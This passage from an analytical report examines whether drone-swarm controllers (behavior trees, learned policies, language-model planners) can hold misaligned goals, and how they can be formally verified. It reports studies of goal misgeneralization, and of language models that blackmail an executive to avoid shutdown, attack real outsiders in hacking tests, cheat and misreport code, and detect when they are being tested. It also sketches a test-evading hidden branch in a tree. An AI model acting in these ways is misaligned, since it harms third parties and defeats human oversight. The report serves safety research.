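In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one of them be intelligent, because of how each processes information. He imagines a machine that converses like an intelligent person but only looks up each reply in a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. He quotes Michael Dummett for the opposing view, that a robot behaving in all the right ways would deserve the same description as a human speaker, whatever its internal mechanism.

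A behavior tree could be such a table and copy any planner, with one branch for each possible history of observations. With 20 yes-or-no readings at each of 100 steps, a complete tree would need 2<sup>2,000</sup> branches, a number with about 600 digits, which is far too many to build. But a program could write a partial copy.

Block was writing about intelligence, but the same reasoning supports the premise that having a goal depends on internal workings. It doesn't show that a behavior tree is safe, because a tree that copies a planner's route to the jammer takes the drones to the same place. An engineer should look for the goal in the earlier step, when the planner or a person chose what to put in the branches.

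**A planner inside the tree.** In the six-drone tree, engineers could replace the action "search own strip" with a program that works out which flight path will collect the strongest signal. The controller would still be a behavior tree, but one of its actions would now choose by expected outcomes. That action is an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, and pursuing its objective will take the drone to the jammer. The branches above it can still interrupt it.

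This objection shows that the argument applies to few trees, though it does not refute it. Even "fly home" usually contains a route planner, whose narrow objective might be the shortest path. The robots of Lee and colleagues work backward from a result they need and add steps to their own trees, so they also choose by expected outcomes. Dantas and colleagues put a learned policy in one node. For each of these systems, the useful question is what the planner or policy is allowed to choose and for how long.

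Judged by its behavior, a group of drones can seem to have a goal even if no single drone does. In John Sauter's example, each simulated wolf follows two simple rules, and together the wolves surround the moose. Similarly, when drone 4 of the six crashes, another takes over its strip, and the group still searches the whole area. Kenton and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, a goal-directed system can emerge from components that are not agents themselves. They mean the parts of a training setup, so this is only an analogy for a swarm, but it rules out simply assuming that harmless drones make a harmless swarm.

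Whether a group of drones has a goal depends on how the drones coordinate. If they only follow the tree, the group fails the test of changed effects, because the drones would keep flying up and down their strips even if every camera were covered. In an auction, each drone only follows written rules to calculate its own bid, an estimate of what a task would require of it. But the group compares these bids to assign the task, so it chooses by expected outcomes. Its objective is whatever the bids measure. If they measure flying time but not danger, the group will keep sending the nearest drone into range of the same missile battery.

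This is the most damaging objection because it can apply even when every individual tree is plain. But people wrote the bidding formula, so the bad objective is a misspecification that they can find and change. The ring around the moose is harder to address because no formula for it exists. A group could settle into a harmful pattern like this without comparing any outcomes. The pattern would then be an unintended behavior rather than a goal, but it would be just as dangerous while it lasted.

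**A harmful purpose in the script.** Suppose somebody adds this branch near the top of the tree:

```
Sequence
  Condition: no link to the commander for 10 minutes?
  Condition: outside the test range?
  Action:    fly to stored position
```

Each line looks reasonable, since a drone that has lost its link might well go to a meeting point. But if the stored position is an enemy airfield, the branch delivers the drones to the enemy, and its second condition keeps it from running in any flight at the test range. The tree then behaves well under test and badly afterward, much like a deceptive controller.

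The difference is that a person formed this purpose and the tree only carries it out, as a thermostat carries out its designer's. The tree, which has no model of the test, can't invent a better disguise if somebody finds the branch, but its author can. Removing the branch without finding the author therefore solves only part of the problem.

A behavior tree's author could also be a language model, as in CommandSwarm. If the model had a misaligned goal, it could write that goal into a tree that contained only permitted actions, and the tree would pass the check that Majeed and Majid describe. The goal would then still affect the drones' behavior after the model's part in the mission had ended. Having a language model write the plan in advance, instead of planning throughout the mission, therefore doesn't rule out a misaligned goal, but it does let people and checking tools examine a fixed,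 written plan before takeoff.

The argument therefore supports only the narrow claim that a plain tree can't form a goal or find new means to one. It can still carry out someone else's harmful purpose. A fixed learned policy may be similar during flight, since it also carries out what an earlier process put there. But a tree's rules were written by a person and can be read by others, while training may have given the policy an unwanted goal that nobody ever had or wrote down.

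### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation to a conference in London, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. The operator sometimes said no, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

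No such simulation took place. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run one. Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). The story is not evidence of how drones behave. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible, and whether it is depends on the controller's design.

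As told, the story describes a misspecified objective. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four. A drone that obeys scores 60, but it can score 100 by killing the operator first. A penalty of 30 points for killing the operator still leaves 70, more than the drone gets by obeying. A penalty of 50 makes obeying the better choice of the two, but the drone can still score 100 by destroying the communications tower, which carries no penalty.

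These sums work only if the drone may fire when it hears nothing from the operator. If it needs approval for each strike, killing the operator or cutting the link ends its chances of scoring. The War Zone asked whether the system, if it needed human approval to strike, had been able to rewrite its own limits. A simpler explanation within the story would be that the operator could veto strikes but did not have to approve them.

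A plain behavior tree does not select actions to earn points. It would attack the operator only if somebody wrote an action and a trigger condition for doing so, which would be sabotage, or made a mistake that put the operator's position on the target list, which would be an ordinary error. The tree would not go on to attack the tower after engineers had corrected the fault.

To learn this attack, a policy would need both the bad reward and a simulator in which weapons can destroy the operator and the tower, and destroying them stops the vetoes. If the simulator only supplies each veto as a number, with no simulated person or tower behind it, the drones can't learn to prevent vetoes through practice. The drones would also have to hit the operator by chance during training, probably many times, before the reward could reinforce the attack. A policy that had learned to search through plans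 internally might work out the attack without practicing it, but it would still need some model of where vetoes come from.

A language-model planner could attack the tower without that practice, because its training text already contains a great deal about operators, radio links and towers. It would need an order that put destroying the missile sites above obeying the operator, or one that it interpreted that way. The order might not mention the tower. The planner would also need a function that accepts the tower's coordinates as a target, and no other program that blocks the attack. This design needs the fewest special arrangements of the three, but that doesn't show how often a model would attack the tower.

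The War Zone also asked why the drone in the story lost points for attacking its own side, when its designers could have made such attacks impossible, for instance with a geographic limit. With a penalty, the controller can still choose the attack if the expected gain in points outweighs the loss. A separate program that blocks weapon release near the operator would work whether the controller was a faulty behavior tree, a learned policy or a language model, but it would protect the tower only if someone had listed the tower as protected too.

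## Evidence of misaligned goals in learned policies and language models

Researchers have seen trained systems pursue goals that their trainers did not intend, although nobody ran the simulation that Hamilton described. For small policies, the evidence comes from video games and mazes, where an experimenter can move one object and watch what the policy does. For language models, it comes from staged tests and from a few accidents during tests. The language-model evidence is harder to interpret because the models often treat the situation as a possible test.

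### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The main one used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the character generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. It still got past the obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

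The reward was correct, since the policy received it only for reaching the coin. But going right produced the same reward in every training level and was apparently easier to learn. A program generated a new layout for each level, but this variety did not help. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made the finished policies far more likely to go for it. Drone engineers could apply this easy remedy by adding a strong jammer to a few simulated missions, but they would have to anticipate jamming.

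Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the policy had learned to head for the wall beside the coin or simply to move right, by making the wall permeable. The character reached the wall in 114 runs and went through it every time. But the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, rated positions just before the wall most highly. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward, so engineers can't reliably infer a policy's goal from its critic.

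In another of their experiments, a policy earned a reward only for opening chests, and it needed a key for each one. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, and the policy learned to collect keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A drone policy could similarly learn to value a means of finding the radar, such as gaining altitude or staying in radio contact, and pursue it when it no longer helps.

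### Longer missions and misleading partners

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added five examples. In one, a grid world, a policy gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shield, both are destroyed. One policy trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, and then ran for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples than a policy trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this.

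The policy's own success in this experiment created a situation that was missing from its training, without any change in the outside world. Drones trained on ten-minute missions with an active jammer could have the same trouble in the eleventh minute, after they have flown clear of the jammer.

In another example, a policy had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and a scripted partner often showed the way during training. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The policy followed it anyway and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though it could observe that it was losing points. When they instead turned the policy's camera image upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and lost few points. The policy lost many more points in the first case because it was still skilled enough to follow the partner.

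A drone in flight usually receives no reward signal, so it would have even less information than this policy had. If its teammates were always right in training, it might follow a teammate with a faulty receiver all the way to the jammer.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. But they found the misled follower by chance in an existing system, so the effect can also occur when no one is trying to produce it.

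### Retraining and rare missions

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a policy is trained for one goal and then retrained for another. They trained 108 policies to find colored shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 learned one goal and then a second. The researchers then put each policy in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

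Nothing in the training determined what a policy should do with two unfamiliar objects, so it could have wandered. Brown and Young checked for this by giving each object a score and assuming that a policy picks A over B with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(score A − score B)</sup>).

If A's score is one point above B's and B's is one point above C's, the policy should choose A over B 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the policies chose more often in about 90 percent of the other pairs. The policies had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them.

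Preferences from the first stage also survived the second. If both goals shared a feature, retraining strengthened the policy's preference for that feature and weakened what it learned about the new feature. If the same held for drones, a policy trained to find radars on trucks and then retrained to find jammers on trucks might end up preferring trucks. A test with jammers on trucks would not reveal this, but a test with a jammer on a boat might.

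These results come from toy mazes and don't show how strong the effect would be in a military simulator. Encouragingly, Brown and Young could predict much of the behavior from the training history with a simple model. A buyer who wants to know what a policy might pursue should therefore ask for its whole training history, not just the latest reward.

The 2 percent remedy depends on missions that reveal the wrong goal being common enough. Suppose a jammer emits a stronger signal than the radar in one simulated mission in 1,000, and reaching the radar is worth 10 points. A policy that always flies to the strongest signal averages 9.99 points, against 10 for one that always finds the radar, so ordinary training barely favors the second. Regret, the gap between the best possible score on a mission and the policy's score, separates them much better, because the worst regret is 10 points for the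 first policy and 0 for the second.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a training method that searches for high-regret missions and trains on them more often. In grid worlds, it resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly varied missions, though it did not always succeed. The researchers also checked that poor scores came from a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill. In the key-and-chest game, for example, at most three chests were within reach, so a simulated mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. The method can only find missions that the simulator can generate, so it cannot find missions with jammers unless someone has programmed jammers into the simulator.

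### No such result for teams of drones

All of these experiments trained one policy at a time. There appears to be no published demonstration of goal misgeneralization in a team of learned policies, or in drones of any kind. The experiment that paired a follower with a misleading partner comes closest, but the partner was scripted.

This absence is weak evidence that teams are safe. Langosco and colleagues note that their formal definition, which distinguishes agents with goals from devices without them, does not naturally fit multi-agent systems. Researchers studying a team would have to decide whether to look for the goal in each drone or in the group. The conditions that produced the effect in games are also easy to meet with drones. The policy has to be skilled enough to cope with new situations, and some simpler cue has to accompany the target throughout training. Langosco and colleagues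 think most realistic training tasks meet both conditions.

### Wrong targets without plans about people

A small policy that finds radars can learn the wrong target because the right and wrong targets are both patterns in its inputs. It is much less likely to conceal that target, because it has no information about the people who test it and is rewarded for one mission at a time (section 5). Shah and colleagues add that a model has no reason to deceive anyone unless it in some sense knows that its actions are not what people intended.

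This reasoning applies to small policies trained for one kind of mission. It would weaken if engineers built the policy from a language model, gave it memory that lasts between missions, or trained it in a simulator where it could influence a simulated supervisor. Langosco and colleagues stress that they did not show a policy searching internally for plans, so even the CoinRun result is evidence of goal-directed behavior, not of any particular mechanism behind it.

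### Blackmail in a fictional company

Language models have the background knowledge that small policies lack. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how 16 models from several developers would use it. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email at a fictional company read that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a control version, with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, none of the models did anything harmful.

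Anthropic called this behavior agentic misalignment. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account, which says that models from every major provider showed at least some willingness to act against their employer when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Some leaked company secrets to a competitor, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

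The control version shows that the models blackmailed people when doing so served their assigned goal or their own continued operation, rather than indiscriminately. This fits the definition of a misaligned goal better than a random lapse would.

### How newer models behave

Newer models have behaved better in tests that give them a comparable chance to act against their employer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. In a later round, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, a British government research body) found that neither of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, attempted sabotage spontaneously. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. This could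 matter for a standing planner, a language model that keeps revising the drones' tasks in flight. It reads a record of its own earlier decisions at every step, so one bad decision could lead to more.

The institute warns that it tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they detected the test. Sabotaging research is also a different behavior from blackmail, so these results don't show how much the 96 percent blackmail rate has fallen.

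Less reassuring evidence came from an accident during a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

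Anthropic had already found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. In each one, the tester had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Such incidents are therefore rare across everything the models do, but the rate depends heavily on the task and can be as high as 9 in 43. Most of the transcripts offered no comparable opportunity.

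In these exercises the evaluators chose the goal, and the model pursued it by means they would have forbidden. This is closer to the drone destroying the communications tower than to the drones circling the jammer. It can be just as harmful, and it shows some of the persistence that section 5 used as a test for goals. When a configuration error made one of its tests impossible to solve, UK AISI found that a model trying to cheat went as far as running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems.

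Findings on resistance to oversight are also concerning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

Developers weigh such evidence in risk reports. Anthropic rates the misalignment risk of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. Outside checks on these reports have been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. They worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it did not use that right. A low rating for a model that Anthropic runs and monitors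 would not automatically apply to a copy that another company had retrained and put on a drone.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is most informative when the system would behave the same way outside it. Language models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, earlier Claude models wrote that they might be in a test in 1 to 3 percent of behavioral audits, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15 percent. Opus 4.6 showed so much evaluation awareness that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without a great deal more work.

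AISI published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Percentages from different tests can't be joined into one curve, but test awareness is clearly rising, and not only in American models. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Armies that want a model they can run on their own hardware may well start from a Chinese one.

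Considering the possibility of a test is not the same as acting on it. Experiments on whether models act on it seem at first to disagree:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found at OpenAI that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference to how safely they acted. Telling them what the evaluation was measuring made a large one, for better if the description was right and for worse if it was wrong.
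- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, fell from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only went from 57 to 53.

The second result is tentative, as peralice says, but it need not contradict the first. The added line revealed that there was a test and also hinted that the test was about conduct. Models' behavior may depend much more on what a test appears to reward than on whether they are in one.

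Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes the related complaint that Anthropic gave little indication in the report on Mythos 5.2 of whether awareness of a test made the model look better or worse. Anthropic's tools detected that such awareness had shaped some choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

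### Contrived scenarios and playing a role

Critics can fairly call the blackmail study contrived. The model learned of the threat, the deadline and the affair within a few emails, and it had few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail. In a real office, it would have other options, such as writing to the executive's boss. On this view, the 96 percent blackmail rate is due more to the scenario than to the models.

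This is a good reason not to treat the rate as a forecast, and Anthropic did not present it as one. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the behavior, because the model attacked outsiders in hacking exercises that nobody had designed to tempt it into doing so. The exercises did tell the model to hack something, so attacking outsiders was only a small further step, but a language model planning military missions would be in the same position. Its normal work may include finding and attacking targets, and only a line on a map or a detail in the order may separate a permitted attack from a forbidden one. In this respect, the hacking exercises resemble a drone mission more closely than the blackmail scenario does.

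The other common objection is that the models were playing a role. Language models learn from many stories, and a story that mentions an affair and a shutdown early on will probably use both later. If the model treats the scenario as fiction, its blackmail attempt is little evidence of its own goals.

In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of runs in which it stated that it thought the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 percent of runs in which it stated that it was in a test. If the model had mainly been acting out a fiction, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that it was in a test. This evidence is only partial, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its choice.

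Researchers at AISI investigated this question after the July incident by rebuilding the exercise as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

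That recommendation is sensible for drones, whatever explains the model's behavior. A planner developed in thousands of simulated missions has good statistical grounds to classify the next mission as a simulation too. If it takes more risks with simulated people, mistaking a real mission for a simulation would endanger real people, whether or not the behavior is called role-play.

### What would carry over to a drone planner

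Whether these findings apply to the language-model planner in a system like Fury depends on how it differs from an office assistant or a simulated hacker. Some of the differences make misaligned behavior less likely.

The model in the blackmail scenario could read other people's mail and write to anyone. A drone planner can only call the functions on its list, which is unlikely to include one for sending threatening messages. But if the planner can assign a strike, one bad call could do more damage than any of the models did in these tests.

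A drone flight is short compared with office work, which leaves little time for a scheme to develop, but a planner still makes many decisions. One model in Park and colleagues' tests took 3.5 seconds per decision. At that speed, a planner would make about 500 decisions in half an hour. A mission can also continue into situations that engineers didn't test, as happened with the policy that kept collecting shields.

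If engineers clear the planner's prompt after every mission, the planner can't carry a plan from one flight to the next, which makes it much harder to work toward anything that takes weeks. Clearing the prompt doesn't help much if the planner writes notes or reports that a later copy reads. It also doesn't remove a goal that training has built into the model's parameters, so that goal would still be there at the next takeoff.

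**Knowledge of its situation.** A language-model planner's prompt has to include where its drones are, what weapons they carry and whether the link to the commander works. This is more information than the policy with positions and signal strengths receives, and a language model can make more use of it. It can distinguish a test range from a front line by the coordinates and infer what a lost link means for supervision. A planner under jamming may therefore be able to tell that nobody is watching, whereas a language model doing office work has to guess.

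Commercial models sometimes refuse to help with violence, so a defense company that builds a planner will probably retrain one or use a version with fewer safeguards. The effect on the model's goals is hard to predict. Brown and Young's maze results suggest that earlier preferences can persist under new ones and that the order of training matters, but their policies were far smaller than a language model. Whatever the effect on its goals, the original developer's safety test results no longer describe the model on the drone, so someone has to repeat the tests.

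If every drone in a fleet runs a copy of the same model, a flaw that shows up in one place could show up across the whole fleet on the same day. If six independently developed planners each had a 1 percent chance of misreading a situation, all six would misread it only once in a trillion cases (0.01<sup>6</sup>). Six copies of one model might all misread it in nearly 1 percent of cases. The copies' inputs would differ somewhat, so the real figure would be between these extremes.

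Better models will not necessarily reduce the risk, because a planner that predicts the enemy well will also predict its own commander well.

### How strong the evidence is for each design

The table separates what researchers have observed from what those observations imply for the mission layer. The observations come from outside drone groups unless otherwise noted.

| Part that chooses | Observed | Inferred for a drone group | Risk of a misaligned goal |
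|---|---|---|---|
| Small learned policy | Skilled pursuit of wrong targets in games and mazes | Likely if a simpler cue always accompanied the target in training | Substantial for a wrong target, very low for a concealed plan |
| Translator | Misread or incomplete orders, including orders to drones | Few decisions in which to pursue anything | Low |
| Plan author | Cheating on coding tasks, and false accounts of the resulting code | Could write an unwanted goal into a valid plan | Moderate before anyone checks the plan, lower afterward |
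| Standing planner | Blackmail in a staged office, and attacks on real outsiders during hacking tests | Could pursue its order by forbidden means, most easily without a radio link | Highest of the three language-model roles, but nobody has measured it |

The evidence for misaligned goals is stronger for learned policies than for language models. Several groups have deliberately produced misaligned goals in learned policies, explained them and largely prevented them in simple settings. The findings probably apply to drones, because engineers train drone policies with the same methods, often the same algorithm. This remains an inference until someone moves the radar in a military simulator and publishes the results.

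A translator could in theory bias every order toward a goal of its own, but no experiment has shown a model doing this. The errors described in section 4 are a more pressing problem for translators.

When peralice looked closely at runs in which Fable 5.2 had seemed honest, the model's descriptions of its solution sometimes gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. This is the most relevant observation for the plan author, because a commander who approves a behavior tree based only on the model's summary would be exposed to the same problem. Reading the tree itself, or checking it with a separate program, removes much of the danger.

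The standing planner has the most knowledge and the least supervision, so its failures could be the worst. The evidence about those failures is also the least direct. It comes from office and computer-network settings, often from models that suspected they were being tested, and it mostly concerns models using forbidden means rather than pursuing goals of their own. This evidence is enough to assume that a planner might treat a boundary line or a veto as an obstacle to its task, but not to estimate how often it would.

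## What can be proved, tested or enforced

Suppose a commander wants to know before takeoff whether the drones will stay behind a boundary if the radio link fails. An engineer can try to prove that they will from a model of the software, fly enough test missions to show that a breach is unlikely, or install a separate program that turns the drones back. How well each method works depends on whether a behavior tree, a neural network or a language model chooses the next action.

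### Searching every state

Model checking starts with a formal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules for how they change from one step to the next. A state is one combination of values. The engineer specifies a property the model should have, and a program called a model checker follows every possible step from the starting state until it has covered every reachable state. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to the violation. If it finds none, the property holds for the model, but it may not hold for a real drone if the model describes the wind or the drone's radio badly.

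The simplest property is an invariant, which must be true in every reachable state, such as "no drone is beyond the line". Other properties are about time, and small differences in their wording matter. In one example in *BehaVerify*, a drone on a grid may move in any direction at each tick. The claim that it will always eventually reach its goal is false, because it could fly north and south forever, but the claim that it always *can* still reach its goal is true. A commander needs the first claim, and someone could prove only the second by mistake. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express both. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must happen along every run, so it can express only the first.

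A model checker could also find the fault that makes drones 3 and 5 keep taking over strip 4 from each other. The model needs to record only which drone has more charge and which is on its way to the strip. The property is that some drone eventually finishes strip 4. The checker would return something like this:

1. Drone 3 has more charge, so it sets off.
2. It uses charge on the way and falls below drone 5, so it turns back and drone 5 sets off.
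3. Drone 5 falls below drone 3, which brings the model back to step 1.

Real drones would leave this loop when their batteries ran low. The model omits the actual battery charge, which keeps the search small, and the search can still find the fault.

### Fast checks of written trees

BehaVerify translates a behavior tree into a model that an existing checker can search. It compresses a whole tick into one step, whereas an obvious translation makes every visit to a node a separate step. BehaVerify checked a tree of 2,055 nodes in 2.24 seconds for a CTL property and in about two and a half minutes for an LTL property. With the obvious translation, the CTL check exceeded a five-minute limit at 519 nodes.

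The task was easier than the node count suggests, because the tree was an artificial benchmark whose only variables were a counter and a yes-or-no value, so its model had about 8,200 possible states. A drone tree with just over 30 nodes was harder to check, because its model included the drone's position in three dimensions and could reach about 7 million states. Checking that the drone stayed within its height limits took 87 seconds. When the researchers rewrote the tree to keep its memory on the blackboard instead of in the nodes, the same check took half a second. An engineer who expects to verify a tree should therefore write it that way from the start.

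This drone tree also contained the battery fault mentioned earlier, in which a node with memory kept sending the tick straight back to the action in progress, skipping the check for a critical battery. The tree was a close but not exact recreation of a published example, though the researchers attribute the flaw to the tree itself. They found it because checks had become so quick and easy to write that they tried more.

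People wrote this tree by hand, and anyone could read it, but it was still wrong. Proving that the drone would stay within its height limits didn't help either, since a drone can do that and still run out of battery.

### A small network checked exactly

BehaVerify can also check a tree that contains a neural network, provided the network has few possible inputs. In the paper's example, a drone flies to random goals on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles, and a network replaces the usual route-planning program. The network receives four whole numbers that give the positions of the drone and the goal, and it chooses one of four directions or no move. Each number has 10 possible values, so BehaVerify ran the network on all 10,000 possible inputs and put the answers in a table. The model checker then searched the table together with the tree and the grid, without any approximation.

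The researchers trained two networks, one that gave the right answer on all its training data and one that was right 99.95 percent of the time. The checker proved in about a second that neither would ever hit an obstacle. It also proved that the first network would always reach any goal that was not itself an obstacle. The second network failed this test, with a counterexample in which the drone stopped short of its goal and never moved again.

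An accuracy of 99.95 percent allows five mistakes in 10,000 situations, and one can be enough to cause an endless wait. If the network wrongly chooses "no move", nothing changes, so at the next tick it receives the same four numbers and gives the same wrong answer. Checking the network alone would show only one poor choice among thousands. The checker has to analyze the network, the tree and the grid together to find the endless wait.

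Learned parts with few possible input combinations can therefore be as open to proof as a script. The number of combinations mattered here, while the size of the networks (each had a layer of 1,000 neurons) hardly did. If a network had eight inputs with 100 possible values each, the table would need 10<sup>16</sup> rows and take more than 300 years to fill at a million rows per second.

### From one drone to six

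Groups run into the same multiplication. Suppose each drone has only 1,000 states, for example 50 positions, 10 battery levels and a working or broken radio. Any state of one drone can occur with any state of the others, so six drones have

1,000<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>18</sup>

joint states. A program that examined a billion states per second would need about 32 years. Adding a seventh drone would raise this to 32,000 years.

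These figures exaggerate some of the difficulty because modern model checkers handle large sets of states together, and many combinations can never occur. The drone tree above could reach only 7 million of the roughly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> states it had on paper. But drones that fly independently can reach far more combinations than one drone following a fixed routine.

Engineers can also divide the problem. A collision always involves two drones, so they can check the 15 pairs in a group of six, with a million joint states per pair, instead of the whole group. This works only if the model of each pair allows for everything the other four drones might do. It doesn't work for properties that depend on all six drones at once, such as whether any drone is searching strip 4.

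### How proofs about networks work

When a network has too many possible inputs to list, verifiers check ranges of inputs instead. Suppose a drone near the boundary line must turn rather than continue, and because of sensor noise, its reading *x* could be anywhere from 1 to 2. The network gives "turn" a score of 3*x* and "continue" a score of 2*x*, and the drone takes the action with the higher score. It will always turn, because 3*x* is greater than 2*x* for every positive *x*.

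A simple verifier calculates each range separately. It finds that "turn" scores between 3 and 6 and "continue" between 2 and 4. These ranges overlap, so it can't rule out a breach. If it splits the readings at 1.4, it gets a clear answer:

| Reading *x* | Score for "turn" | Score for "continue" | Always turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 4 | Can't tell |
| 1 to 1.4 | 3 to 4.2 | 2 to 2.8 | Yes |
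| 1.4 to 2 | 4.2 to 6 | 2.8 to 4 | Yes |

Splitting one input took two cases. Splitting each of 14 inputs in half takes 16,384, and splitting each into ten parts takes 10<sup>14</sup>. Better tools track how the scores depend on each other and need fewer splits, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

This kind of check covers a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls single-step checks the most mature verification tools, but notes that a policy can pass at every step and still reach an unsafe state as small errors add up. Checks over many steps must also model the drone's surroundings, and their ranges tend to widen with each step. If a range grew by just 1 percent per step, it would be 2.7 times as wide after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as wide after 1,000,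 which a drone making ten decisions a second would reach in 100 seconds.

Two friendly competitions give an idea of how large a network can be verified today. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe tests in which a small network steers a simulated vehicle or machine. In one, a car's controller with five layers of 20 neurons must avoid a collision for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. They write that very large networks cannot yet be verified.

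Tests of a network alone, without a vehicle or surroundings, can use much bigger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list test networks with up to 138 million parameters in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest classifies images, and the test is whether slight changes to the pixels, in some cases to only one pixel, can change its answer. This is very different from checking where a drone will be in ten minutes. One benchmark used transformers, the type of network behind language models, which its designers deliberately shrank to about 70,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. The models on Fury's vehicles have about 10 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many.

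### Teams and memory

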